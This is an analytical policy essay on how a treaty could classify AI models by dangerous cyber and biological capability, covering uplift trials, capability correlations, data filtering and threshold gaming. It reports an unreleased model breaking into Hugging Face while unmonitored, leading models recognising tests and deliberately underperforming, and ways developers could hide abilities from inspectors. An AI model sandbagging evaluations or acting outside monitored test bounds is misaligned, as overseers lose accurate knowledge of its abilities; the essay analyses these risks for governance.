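Cyber tests often use simulated networks, in which a model has to break into one computer and work its way to a target on another. These tests are safe and easy to repeat, but a simulation may lack the alert defenders and untidy systems of a real company. Cyber testers can also let the model attempt the dangerous act itself, which would be unthinkable in biology. If the model finds a new flaw in a real program, the testers can report it to the maker to fix. Karnofsky suggests letting skilled staff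 use a model to attack consenting partners, under the rules that professional security testers follow.

OpenAI tested its model Astra on real software in 2026. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), in expert-led tests Astra found zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits (programs or techniques that use a flaw to break in) for them.

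Finding zero-days is strong evidence of ability, because the model can't have memorised the answers from its training data, but it is weaker evidence that Astra matches the wording of the entry. OpenAI's wording requires a model to produce working exploits for zero-days of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the result, describes a model that can do this with the right tools and access, and without a person "guiding each step". Someone who chooses the target and sets up the tools has intervened, though perhaps not in a way that matters. A company can decide for itself whether such help counts, but two rival governments would need to agree on how much human experts may do.

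The tests can be dangerous too. During testing in 2026, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. An international inspectorate would need secure test sites before testing models for this hazard.

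### Testing for autonomy and AI research

To test autonomy, testers give a model long tasks to finish on its own. METR's time horizons come from such tasks. For AI research, Karnofsky points to collections of tasks that resemble the work of research engineers, such as MLE-bench and RE-Bench. Some of the most important research needs a lot of computing power and takes months to show results, so any practical test covers only part of the work.

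METR built RE-Bench in 2024 from seven research-engineering problems, and compared AI agents with 61 human experts who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved a lot since then, but a treaty entry that requires "expert level" must still specify the time allowed, because whether a model outperforms experts can depend on it.

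Developers can instead watch for a change in the overall pace of progress, which is the approach in the second half of Anthropic's entry. The overall pace reflects the slow, open-ended work that short tests omit. But the evidence appears only after progress has begun to accelerate, which is late for a treaty that aims to prevent the acceleration.

### Why "significant help" is hard to turn into a pass mark

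Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve company frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The study assessed the companies' written policies, not their practices, and the scoring required judgement. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

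The low scores partly reflect how hard the problem is. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 75% on governance, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies know how to appoint a risk officer, but none has shown how to derive a threshold from an acceptable level of risk.

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose that one model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 3%, and another raises an expert's from 40% to 60%. The first model triples the chance, and the second multiplies it by only 1.5. But if a hundred people of each kind tried, the first model would lead to two more weapons and the second to twenty. A pass mark based on ratios would stop the first model and allow the second. To choose properly, drafters need an estimate of the harm:

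expected extra harm = number of people who try × rise in their chance of success × damage from each success

A trial measures only the middle term. The number of people who would try depends on how many terrorists and hostile states there are, and intelligence agencies have at best a rough idea of that. The damage could vary from a few deaths to trillions of dollars. Even if negotiators had all three numbers, they would still have to decide how much expected harm to accept in return for the model's benefits.

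Anthropic set numerical thresholds for one trial in 2025. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. Those with only the internet averaged 25% and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic's analysts had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. But each average was uncertain by 13 percentage points. If the true figures were 38% and 50%, the uplift was only 1.3 times, and if they were 12% and 76%, it was more than 6. The trial therefore could not establish whether the uplift was above or below either threshold.

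Larger trials would help, but to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10% by the usual statistical standards, testers would need about 430 people in each group. The 2025 laboratory trial was unusually large for this field, and it had fewer than 80 in each.

Anthropic now defends some vagueness as unavoidable, conceding in its policy that AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low and lets them choose the evidence. Developers can then use better tests as soon as they exist, whereas a fixed question set might be useless within a year. Karnofsky adds that vague thresholds did little harm while models failed easy tests, because those models were below the threshold under almost any interpretation.

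Neither defence helps negotiators much. They would be writing entries for models that pass the easy tests, and the parties would have reasons to read the wording differently. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge whether a developer's arguments are adequate. A treaty could create such a body, but the body would then make most of the decisions that the entry's wording appears to settle, and states would argue about its membership instead of the wording.

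### When tests can't rule an ability out

Companies have already had to classify models on inconclusive evidence, and have several times chosen the stricter class. After its 2025 trial, Anthropic adopted stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar approach to biology that year, and *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it did the same with Astra.

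OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of cyber ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later with additional safeguards.

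The stricter class made development slower and more computationally demanding. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. Constantin reports that new monitoring, which examines every token a model produces, added about 20% to the computation required, and that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks. The company also announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023. So the first model to approach the highest class led OpenAI to revise the rules for that class, and treaty drafters should probably expect the same pressure to revise theirs.

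AI research has been harder to classify. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the November documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". But the next day, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

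Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. A treaty that classifies models would have no category for the second conclusion. Negotiators would have to either let an entry on the list apply to a developer, with duties that cover all its research, or leave out the form of this hazard that Anthropic believes it has reached.

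These decisions were also voluntary, and each company judged its own evidence. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones set the pace of development. A treaty that bound all the leading developers would remove much of that concern, and could impose firmer duties than any company has set for itself.

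### A draft entry for biological weapons

The following entry uses the strongest features of the existing texts. The figures are only illustrative.

| Part | Draft wording | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A biological weapon that could plausibly cause more than $100 billion in damage | Whether to count money or deaths |
| Actor | A person with an undergraduate science degree, no specialist experience, and six months to work | Whether state programmes need a separate entry |
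| Uplift | The model raises the success rate in a laboratory trial by at least 10 percentage points, compared with the internet and the AI models of 2023 | The figure, and the level of acceptable risk that justifies it |
| Test | A secret set of practical questions, then a trial with harmless organisms if the model matches specialists on the questions | Who writes the questions, who runs the trial, and which version of the model they test |
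| Duty | After the questions, declaration and secure storage. After a positive trial, no release until inspectors have tried and failed to break the safeguards | Whether the developer may use the model internally |
| Doubt | The model stays off the market until the trial rules out an uplift of 10 points | A deadline, and who pays for a larger trial |

This entry would have cleared the models tested in the 2025 laboratory trial. The AI group did slightly worse than the control group, and the statistical uncertainty allows for a true rise of at most about seven points. If negotiators had set the threshold at five points instead of ten, the same result would have kept the models off the market, because the trial was too small to rule out a rise of that size. The row on doubt would have determined the outcome, although negotiators might spend most of their time on the row on uplift.

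The baseline is hard to apply because search engines now answer many questions with AI. A control group using today's internet would get help from models much newer than those of 2023. Testers would have to give the group an old copy of the web, or block the AI answers and accept that some AI-written pages would remain.

Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would show what a thief or a determined user could get from it, but the developer would have to give inspectors a more dangerous product than the one it sells. The test questions also need protection, because a good set might teach a reader which steps matter. But few states would let a rival write the questions in secret, and none could check that the questions were fair without seeing them.

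Trials also take time. This one ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared about half a year later, in February 2026. At the recent pace, the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about seven points in that time, so trial results would often describe models that developers had already replaced. An inspectorate could run one or two large trials a year to check whether the secret questions still predicted real help. For most models, the questions alone would determine whether the entry applied.

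## Does general capability predict dangerous capability?

If a model's general score reliably predicted the results of slow and costly trials with novices, a treaty could omit most of its list of hazards. Across AI models as a whole, general and dangerous abilities have risen together, most clearly in cyberattacks. But the link is much weaker among models of similar general ability, and some kinds of training break it.

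### Correlations across dozens of models

The most direct study is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). It derives a general score from the first principal component of the results of 27 base language models and 26 chat models on twelve general tests. It then reports the rank correlation between this score and scores on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts close to the knowledge needed for weapons and cyberattacks. Rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

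| WMDP subject | Raw models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.925 | 0.875 |
| Chemistry | 0.908 | 0.811 |
| Cyber | 0.884 | 0.860 |

(The original coefficients are negative, because Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores so that a higher number meant a safer model.)

These correlations are high. With a correlation of 0.875, in roughly 85% of randomly chosen pairs of models, the one with the higher general score also does better on the biology questions. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing.

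There are several reasons to discount these results. The general tests included medical questions and an exam that covers virology, so the two scores partly measured the same knowledge. WMDP also rewards skill at multiple-choice tests, since always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024, all far weaker than today's.

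A newer comparison, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, gives lower figures, though it covers ordinary benchmarks rather than hazards. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If a test of dangerous virology behaves like a benchmark from another category, the generally stronger of two models would score higher on it about 75% of the time. Even that may be too high for models of the same generation. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher between benchmarks that cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

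### Trends since 2024

More recent evidence on hazards mostly shows trends over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading models. Between late 2023 and 2025, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 40% on hour-long software tasks, and from under 9% to 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks. Their success rate on simplified steps towards self-replication rose from 5% to 60%. Models overtook people with PhDs on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher.

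Any two abilities that both improve for three years will be correlated over time, so these trends can't show how dangerous a model with a low general score might be. Comparing how fast the abilities grow is more informative. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is about sixfold growth a year. According to the Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, METR's results imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks, or about sevenfold growth a year. But as recently as November 2025, the Institute's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks had been eight months, which is less than threefold growth a year. A treaty that used a general score to stand in for cyber ability would have needed a way to quickly correct the conversion between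 the two.

General capability probably predicts cyber capability well, because breaking into computers requires much the same skills as other programming. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the Institute's view that cyber ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the Washington think tank CSIS expects most other abilities to emerge less evenly, because cyber operations take place entirely online and training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding.

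Even in cyber, some models depart from the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) builds a separate index from about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If a model like Mythos Preview had an ordinary general score for its release date, a treaty that relied on that score would treat it as no more dangerous than the trend predicted.

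A small gap in general scores can also go with a large gap in cyber ability. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke in on every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161, a gap of about four months of progress. The index puts these models in the right order, which supports using it, but nobody could have predicted from the index alone that the change from never to always would fall between 161 and 166.

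In biology, the closest equivalent is the Bio Capabilities Index from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks. The index uses the same method as the ECI. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* shows scores on the index rising over successive generations of models, along with cyber ability. SecureBio expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually rather than at a clear threshold, because someone still has to get materials and do the laboratory work.

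### How a correlation of 0.9 can hide many errors

A treaty that uses a general capability score to identify dangerous models may cover harmless models (false alarms) or fail to cover dangerous ones (misses). Either error can be common even if general and dangerous capability are highly correlated across all models.

Suppose there are 300 models, three at each general score from 1 to 100. In each group of three, one model's biology score equals its general score. Another had extra training in biology, and its biology score is 17 points higher. The last had less biology in its training, and its biology score is 17 points lower. The correlation between the two scores is 0.90, about the same as in the 2024 study. A model is dangerous if its biology score is above 90, which is true of 37 models.

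The treaty's inspectors don't know the biology scores, so they use the general score. The table shows what happens with two different thresholds:

| Inspect models with a general score above … | Models inspected | Dangerous models found | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| 73 | 81 | 37 | 44 | 0 |

With a threshold of 90, a third of the inspections are false alarms, and the treaty misses 17 of the 37 dangerous models, or 46%. All 17 had extra training in biology and have general scores between 74 and 90. With a threshold of 73, the treaty catches every dangerous model, but more than half of the inspections are false alarms.

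With a threshold of 90, the treaty still classifies 273 of the 300 models (91%) correctly, but 253 of those are harmless models below the threshold, most of them so weak that no one would have suspected them. The correlation is misleading for the same reason. It mostly reflects the huge difference between the weakest and strongest models. Seventeen points is small by comparison, but enough to change the class of a model near the threshold. Among the 81 models with general scores from 74 to 100, the correlation is only 0.49.

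The number of errors depends on how common specialised models are. If only one model in ten had extra biology training and one in ten had less, the correlation would rise to 0.97, but the treaty would still miss 16% of the dangerous models. Nobody has published figures showing which case better describes the leading models of 2026.

A direct test of the hazard can also be poor at separating the leading models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares several models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider possible weapons. All of them beat the human experts, with scores from 48.3% to 61%, and one percentage point separated the top five. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative about new models,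 and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks. So a biology test would reduce the errors in the example only if it had enough difficult questions to separate models near the threshold.

### Models trained only on biology

The clearest exceptions to the link between general and dangerous capability are narrow models trained on protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text. Such a model might predict how a mutation will change a protein, but it can't answer an exam question or write a program, so studies that correlate general scores with hazards leave it out.

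Testers need different methods for these models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes two. In one, testers use the model's scores to rank mutations by predicted effect, then compare the ranking with laboratory measurements. In the other, they check how well information inside the model predicts virulence, measured by the median lethal dose.

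The United States once had a rule for narrow biological models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, with its general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Take a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes

6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ operations,

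so its developer would have had to report it. A developer of a general model could have used about 800 times as much computation without reporting anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The lower threshold reflected the failure of a general yardstick for these models, but it was still a crude measure of danger. It treated a model for designing detergent enzymes the same as one for predicting how viruses evade the immune system if both used the same amount of computation. It was also unclear which threshold applied to a model trained half on sequences and half on English text.

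Narrow models may be less dangerous than their abilities suggest, because a novice might not know which one to use or what to make of its output. General models could help with both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools, from planning an experiment to automating the laboratory. The research organisation RAND has tested whether seven leading agents could choose the right biological tool for a task. It also studied how they worked with two real tools, EVEscape, which predicts mutations that help a virus escape antibodies, and ESM3, which designs proteins.

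A general agent can plan a task and use a narrow biological model to make the specialist predictions. A general score would measure the agent's capability, but it would not rise when someone published a new biological model for the agent to use. A list with an entry for biological weapons could cover the combination, but only if inspectors tested the two together.

### Removing biology from the training data

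Developers can also make a model that is generally capable but knows little about dangerous biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. Some models learned from unfiltered text, and others from text without documents about dangerous biology.

For the strongest filter, a language model drew up a list of technical terms from scientific papers, and every document that contained at least two of them was removed. This cut 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training. In a more careful version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

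The researchers tested the models on biology questions from WMDP, leaving out those that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which models had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others. They showed no apparent loss on 53 subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. A general scale would therefore have put the filtered and unfiltered models in the same class.

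The effect was also hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps, on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the models still did not learn most of what the filter had removed. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used only ordinary encyclopedia articles.

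But the experiment has important limits:

- **Outside information.** The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, though its user could often do the same search without it.
- **Combined attacks.** No safeguard in the study withstood an attacker who trained the model further and also gave it the relevant text.
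- **Size.** The models were small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one got half of the WMDP biology questions right, when guessing gets a quarter. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the science that the filter left in.
- **Type of test.** The questions measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan an experiment or use laboratory software.

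The UK AI Security Institute likewise describes the evidence for filtering as early and considers it unclear how targeted and effective the method can be in practice. The experiment shows that a developer can separate general ability from one kind of dangerous knowledge in a small model, but this may not hold for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which might be able to find and use the missing information quickly.

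### Extra training in one field

A developer can also raise one ability alone, after pretraining. Meta's Code World Model, which specialises in programming, is a mild example. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it scores at or below similarly capable open models on tests of virology and human pathogens, so its training in code apparently brought no extra ability in dangerous biology. It still scored about as well as human experts on those tests, so a specialist model can have considerable knowledge outside its field.

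Specialised training can take far less computation than pretraining. The further training in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The usual rule of thumb puts that at 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/1,800 of the computation used to pretrain the same model. This training taught the filtered models little, but it undid circuit breaking in an unfiltered model, which already contained the knowledge. Extra training on this scale could therefore change how dangerous a model is in biology without changing its pretraining or, probably, most of its general score.

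Developers can probably specialise a model in cyberattack more easily than in biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an attempted break-in worked, so reinforcement learning can reward thousands of attempts a day. A laboratory experiment may take weeks and requires materials and equipment. But ordinary training in programming already makes a model better at cyberattack, so models that are strong in cyberattack but weak overall may be rare.

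Further work on the same model can also change its class. Epoch AI found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that Anthropic gave to outside organisations in April was much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar change when it received a newer version, which became the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Neither finding shows whether the model's general ability rose by as much, but an inspector who tested only the early version would have underestimated the later version's cyber ability.

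### Danger also depends on safeguards and access

Most of this evidence concerns what a model can do when it tries and nothing stops it. How dangerous a model is in use also depends on three things that general capability predicts poorly: whether it refuses harmful requests, how hard its refusals are to bypass, and who has access to it.

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' general ability, measured by a difficult science test, with how well they resisted attempts to make them break their rules. General ability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Its testers needed ten minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. They eventually succeeded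 with every system they tested.

Other studies had similar results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions when given suitable tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a widely used measure of general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models' hazardous biological knowledge may be independent of how often they refuse harmful requests.

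Refusals can also distort the results of a hazard test. Some newer models score lower on SecureBio's index than older ones from the same company because they refuse to answer risky questions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that on one set of biological questions, human experts scored about 20%, while the models OpenAI released scored about 0% because they always refused. A treaty body that relied on that result would classify the models as harmless, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusals.

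It is also uncertain whether a model that gives good answers can help someone make a real weapon. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. But the large laboratory trial of 2025 found no significant benefit when novices had to do the work by hand. The Institute reports that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, so the results may differ because of the task, the model or how much people use it.

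An open-weight model is much harder to control than a closed model with the same abilities. A company can monitor the use of a closed model, block suspicious customers and fix a weakness when someone finds it, but it can do none of this once people have downloaded the parameters. On cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. A treaty that classified models only by ability, whether general or hazard-specific, would impose the same duties on an open model and a closed one with equal scores.

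## Which approach is easier to game?

Most of the evidence on how general scores relate to dangerous abilities comes from developers who wanted their models to do well. Under a treaty, a high score could lead to inspections or a ban, so some developers would want a low one.

A company could lose months of sales if its model scores just above a threshold. It controls the model and its settings and often runs the tests, but its customers can see how good the product is. A state might want low scores for its own companies' models, or for a military model with no customers, and it can keep inspectors out of buildings. The model itself can also cause a low score. Safety researchers have found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some deliberately do worse when a good result would count against them. The developer may then be as mistaken about the model's abilities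 as the inspectors are.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in 1975, after several central banks had adopted measures of money as targets. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the relationship between the chosen measure and inflation usually broke down once central banks targeted the measure. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

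*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In the weak form, a treaty would lead companies to spend money on lowering their models' scores without making the models less dangerous. In the strong form, the models would become more dangerous, as Kaplan fears would happen if a cap on pretraining loss pushed companies towards reinforcement learning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. A measure that is often slightly wrong may therefore work better, once companies try to lower their scores, than one that is usually exact but occasionally rates a very dangerous model as harmless.

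### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships, the largest warships, to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also capped each navy's total capital-ship tonnage, at 525,000 tons for the United States and 315,000 for Japan (British foreign ministry (FCDO) treaty series, 1924). The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches (treaty text, National Library of New Zealand website). Smaller ships did not count towards the total, so navies built cruisers right up to both limits. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the conference with creating the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns.

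The navies built the most powerful ships the limits allowed. This was not gaming in the sense of changing a weapon's class without changing how dangerous it is, because a 10,000-ton cruiser was much weaker than a battleship. According to the same article, the conference also practically eliminated the battle cruiser. AI companies would probably build up to the limits too, so inspectors should expect many models just below each threshold.

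The negotiators also had to agree on how to weigh a ship. They chose "standard displacement", which included the crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, says no ship was ever in this condition but considers the measure a useful compromise. The American cruiser *Pensacola* displaced 9,100 tons by this measure and 11,512 fully loaded. Testing every model without tools under an AI treaty would be a similar compromise. The scores would be comparable across models but would understate what the models can do in use.

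Some navies also cheated. Naval Gazing calls Japan's Mogami class probably the worst violator of the tonnage limit. Japan built these four ships as light cruisers to comply with the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which restricted heavy cruisers. After Japan stopped complying, it gave them larger guns and reclassified them as heavy cruisers, according to the War Thunder Wiki's *Mogami-class cruiser*. An inspector measuring the guns in 1935 would have correctly classified the ships as light cruisers.

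### Chips below the threshold

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia stock falls after US government restricts export of H800*. Nvidia responded by making two chips with slower connections for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, and Intel later did the same with its Gaudi 2.

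This was legal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Nvidia designed its chips for China around the connection limit, and that US officials believed such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Unlike the cruisers, these chips changed class while keeping most of the ability the rule was meant to restrict.

The US government rewrote the rule in October 2023, and a senior official said the A800 and H800 were targets, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped connection speed as a criterion and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is performance relative to chip area. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into something equally powerful, according to a legal note on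 Mondaq. Exporters also had to notify the government about some chips just below the limits.

A designer could escape the 2022 rule by giving up whichever of the two properties was less valuable. Some hazard entries have the same weakness. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack requires several conditions to be met together, so a developer could argue that a model doesn't meet it because a person has to approve each step. A list is harder to escape than a single entry because a model is covered if it meets any one of them, but that doesn't help if only one entry covers the hazard in question.

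The new rule took effect 13 months after the first. At the recent pace, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 15 points in that time. Companies had asked for longer notice of such changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. If a treaty body announced a stricter threshold months ahead, developers could rush to release models under the old one.

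### Choosing which score to show

Companies already choose their best scores for public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

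To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also simulated choosing the best of many versions, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from twenty.

LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, disputes these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the margins of error of the two identical entries overlap, and that the simulation assumes an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

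Fresh data removes an advantage that comes from luck, as LMArena says, but it can't help if the tested version differs from the one people use. LMArena said the Llama 4 version Meta had submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Under a treaty, a company could submit its weakest version instead of its best. If repeated tests of the same model gave ECI scores with a standard deviation of two points, the lowest of ten results would on average be about three points too low, which would hide more than two months of progress. Deliberately weakening the submitted version could hide much more.

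A company that chose the tests could also choose its class, since a model like GPT-6 Astra scores several points higher in mathematics than in software engineering. A score based on a small set of tests is also easy to influence. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. It warns that a company could raise its model's time horizon by training on those topics, even by accident. A company that wanted a lower score could reduce its model's success rate in that range by 21 percentage points by having it fail three of the 14 tasks.

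A broad index is harder to manipulate. Epoch AI currently lists 59 benchmarks for its ECI. Suppose a treaty's general score were a simple average of ten tests. To lower it by five points through a single test, a company would have to lower that test's result by 50 points. Inspectors would notice, because that is more than the 40 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Lowering all ten results by five points would be less conspicuous, but the model would then have to underperform in every subject.

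Evidence from leaderboards may understate the problem, because raising a score dishonestly is harder than lowering one. Singh and colleagues needed a lot of training data from the Arena to increase a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer that wants its model to fail only needs the model to recognise the test.

### Gaming one entry at a time

If a treaty lists specific hazards, a developer may need to change only one test result. It could do this honestly by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, as the treaty's negotiators would want. Or it could train the model to make plausible mistakes in virology tests while keeping the knowledge. Few customers would notice, since most never ask about dangerous viruses.

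A developer could also divide an ability between models. Suppose making a weapon takes two stages, and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each. Model P helps only with stage one, and model Q only with stage two:

| Help available | Stage one | Stage two | Both stages | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 4% | |
| Model P | 60% | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Model Q | 20% | 60% | 12% | 8 points |
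| P and Q | 60% | 60% | 36% | 32 points |

If the threshold is a rise of ten percentage points, as in the draft entry for biological weapons, both models pass. Yet using both raises a novice's success rate by more than three times the permitted amount. Inspectors would catch this if they tested Q together with P, since adding Q raises the success rate from 12% to 36%. They would still need a fixed baseline to catch a series of smaller increases.

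The same trick works against a general scale. A company could replace one general model with ten specialists and a program that sends each question to the right one. Each specialist would do badly on most of the tests in the index. A treaty could prevent this by counting each product as a single model, whether the company sells it or uses it internally, but this rule would not cover specialists from different companies that a user combines at home.

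A developer could also restore an ability after the inspectors leave, as Japan did with the guns on its Mogami cruisers. O'Brien and colleagues found that undoing a safeguard can take very little training. Adding general ability usually takes far more, but a developer that had only taught a model to hide its general ability could probably reverse that with little training too.

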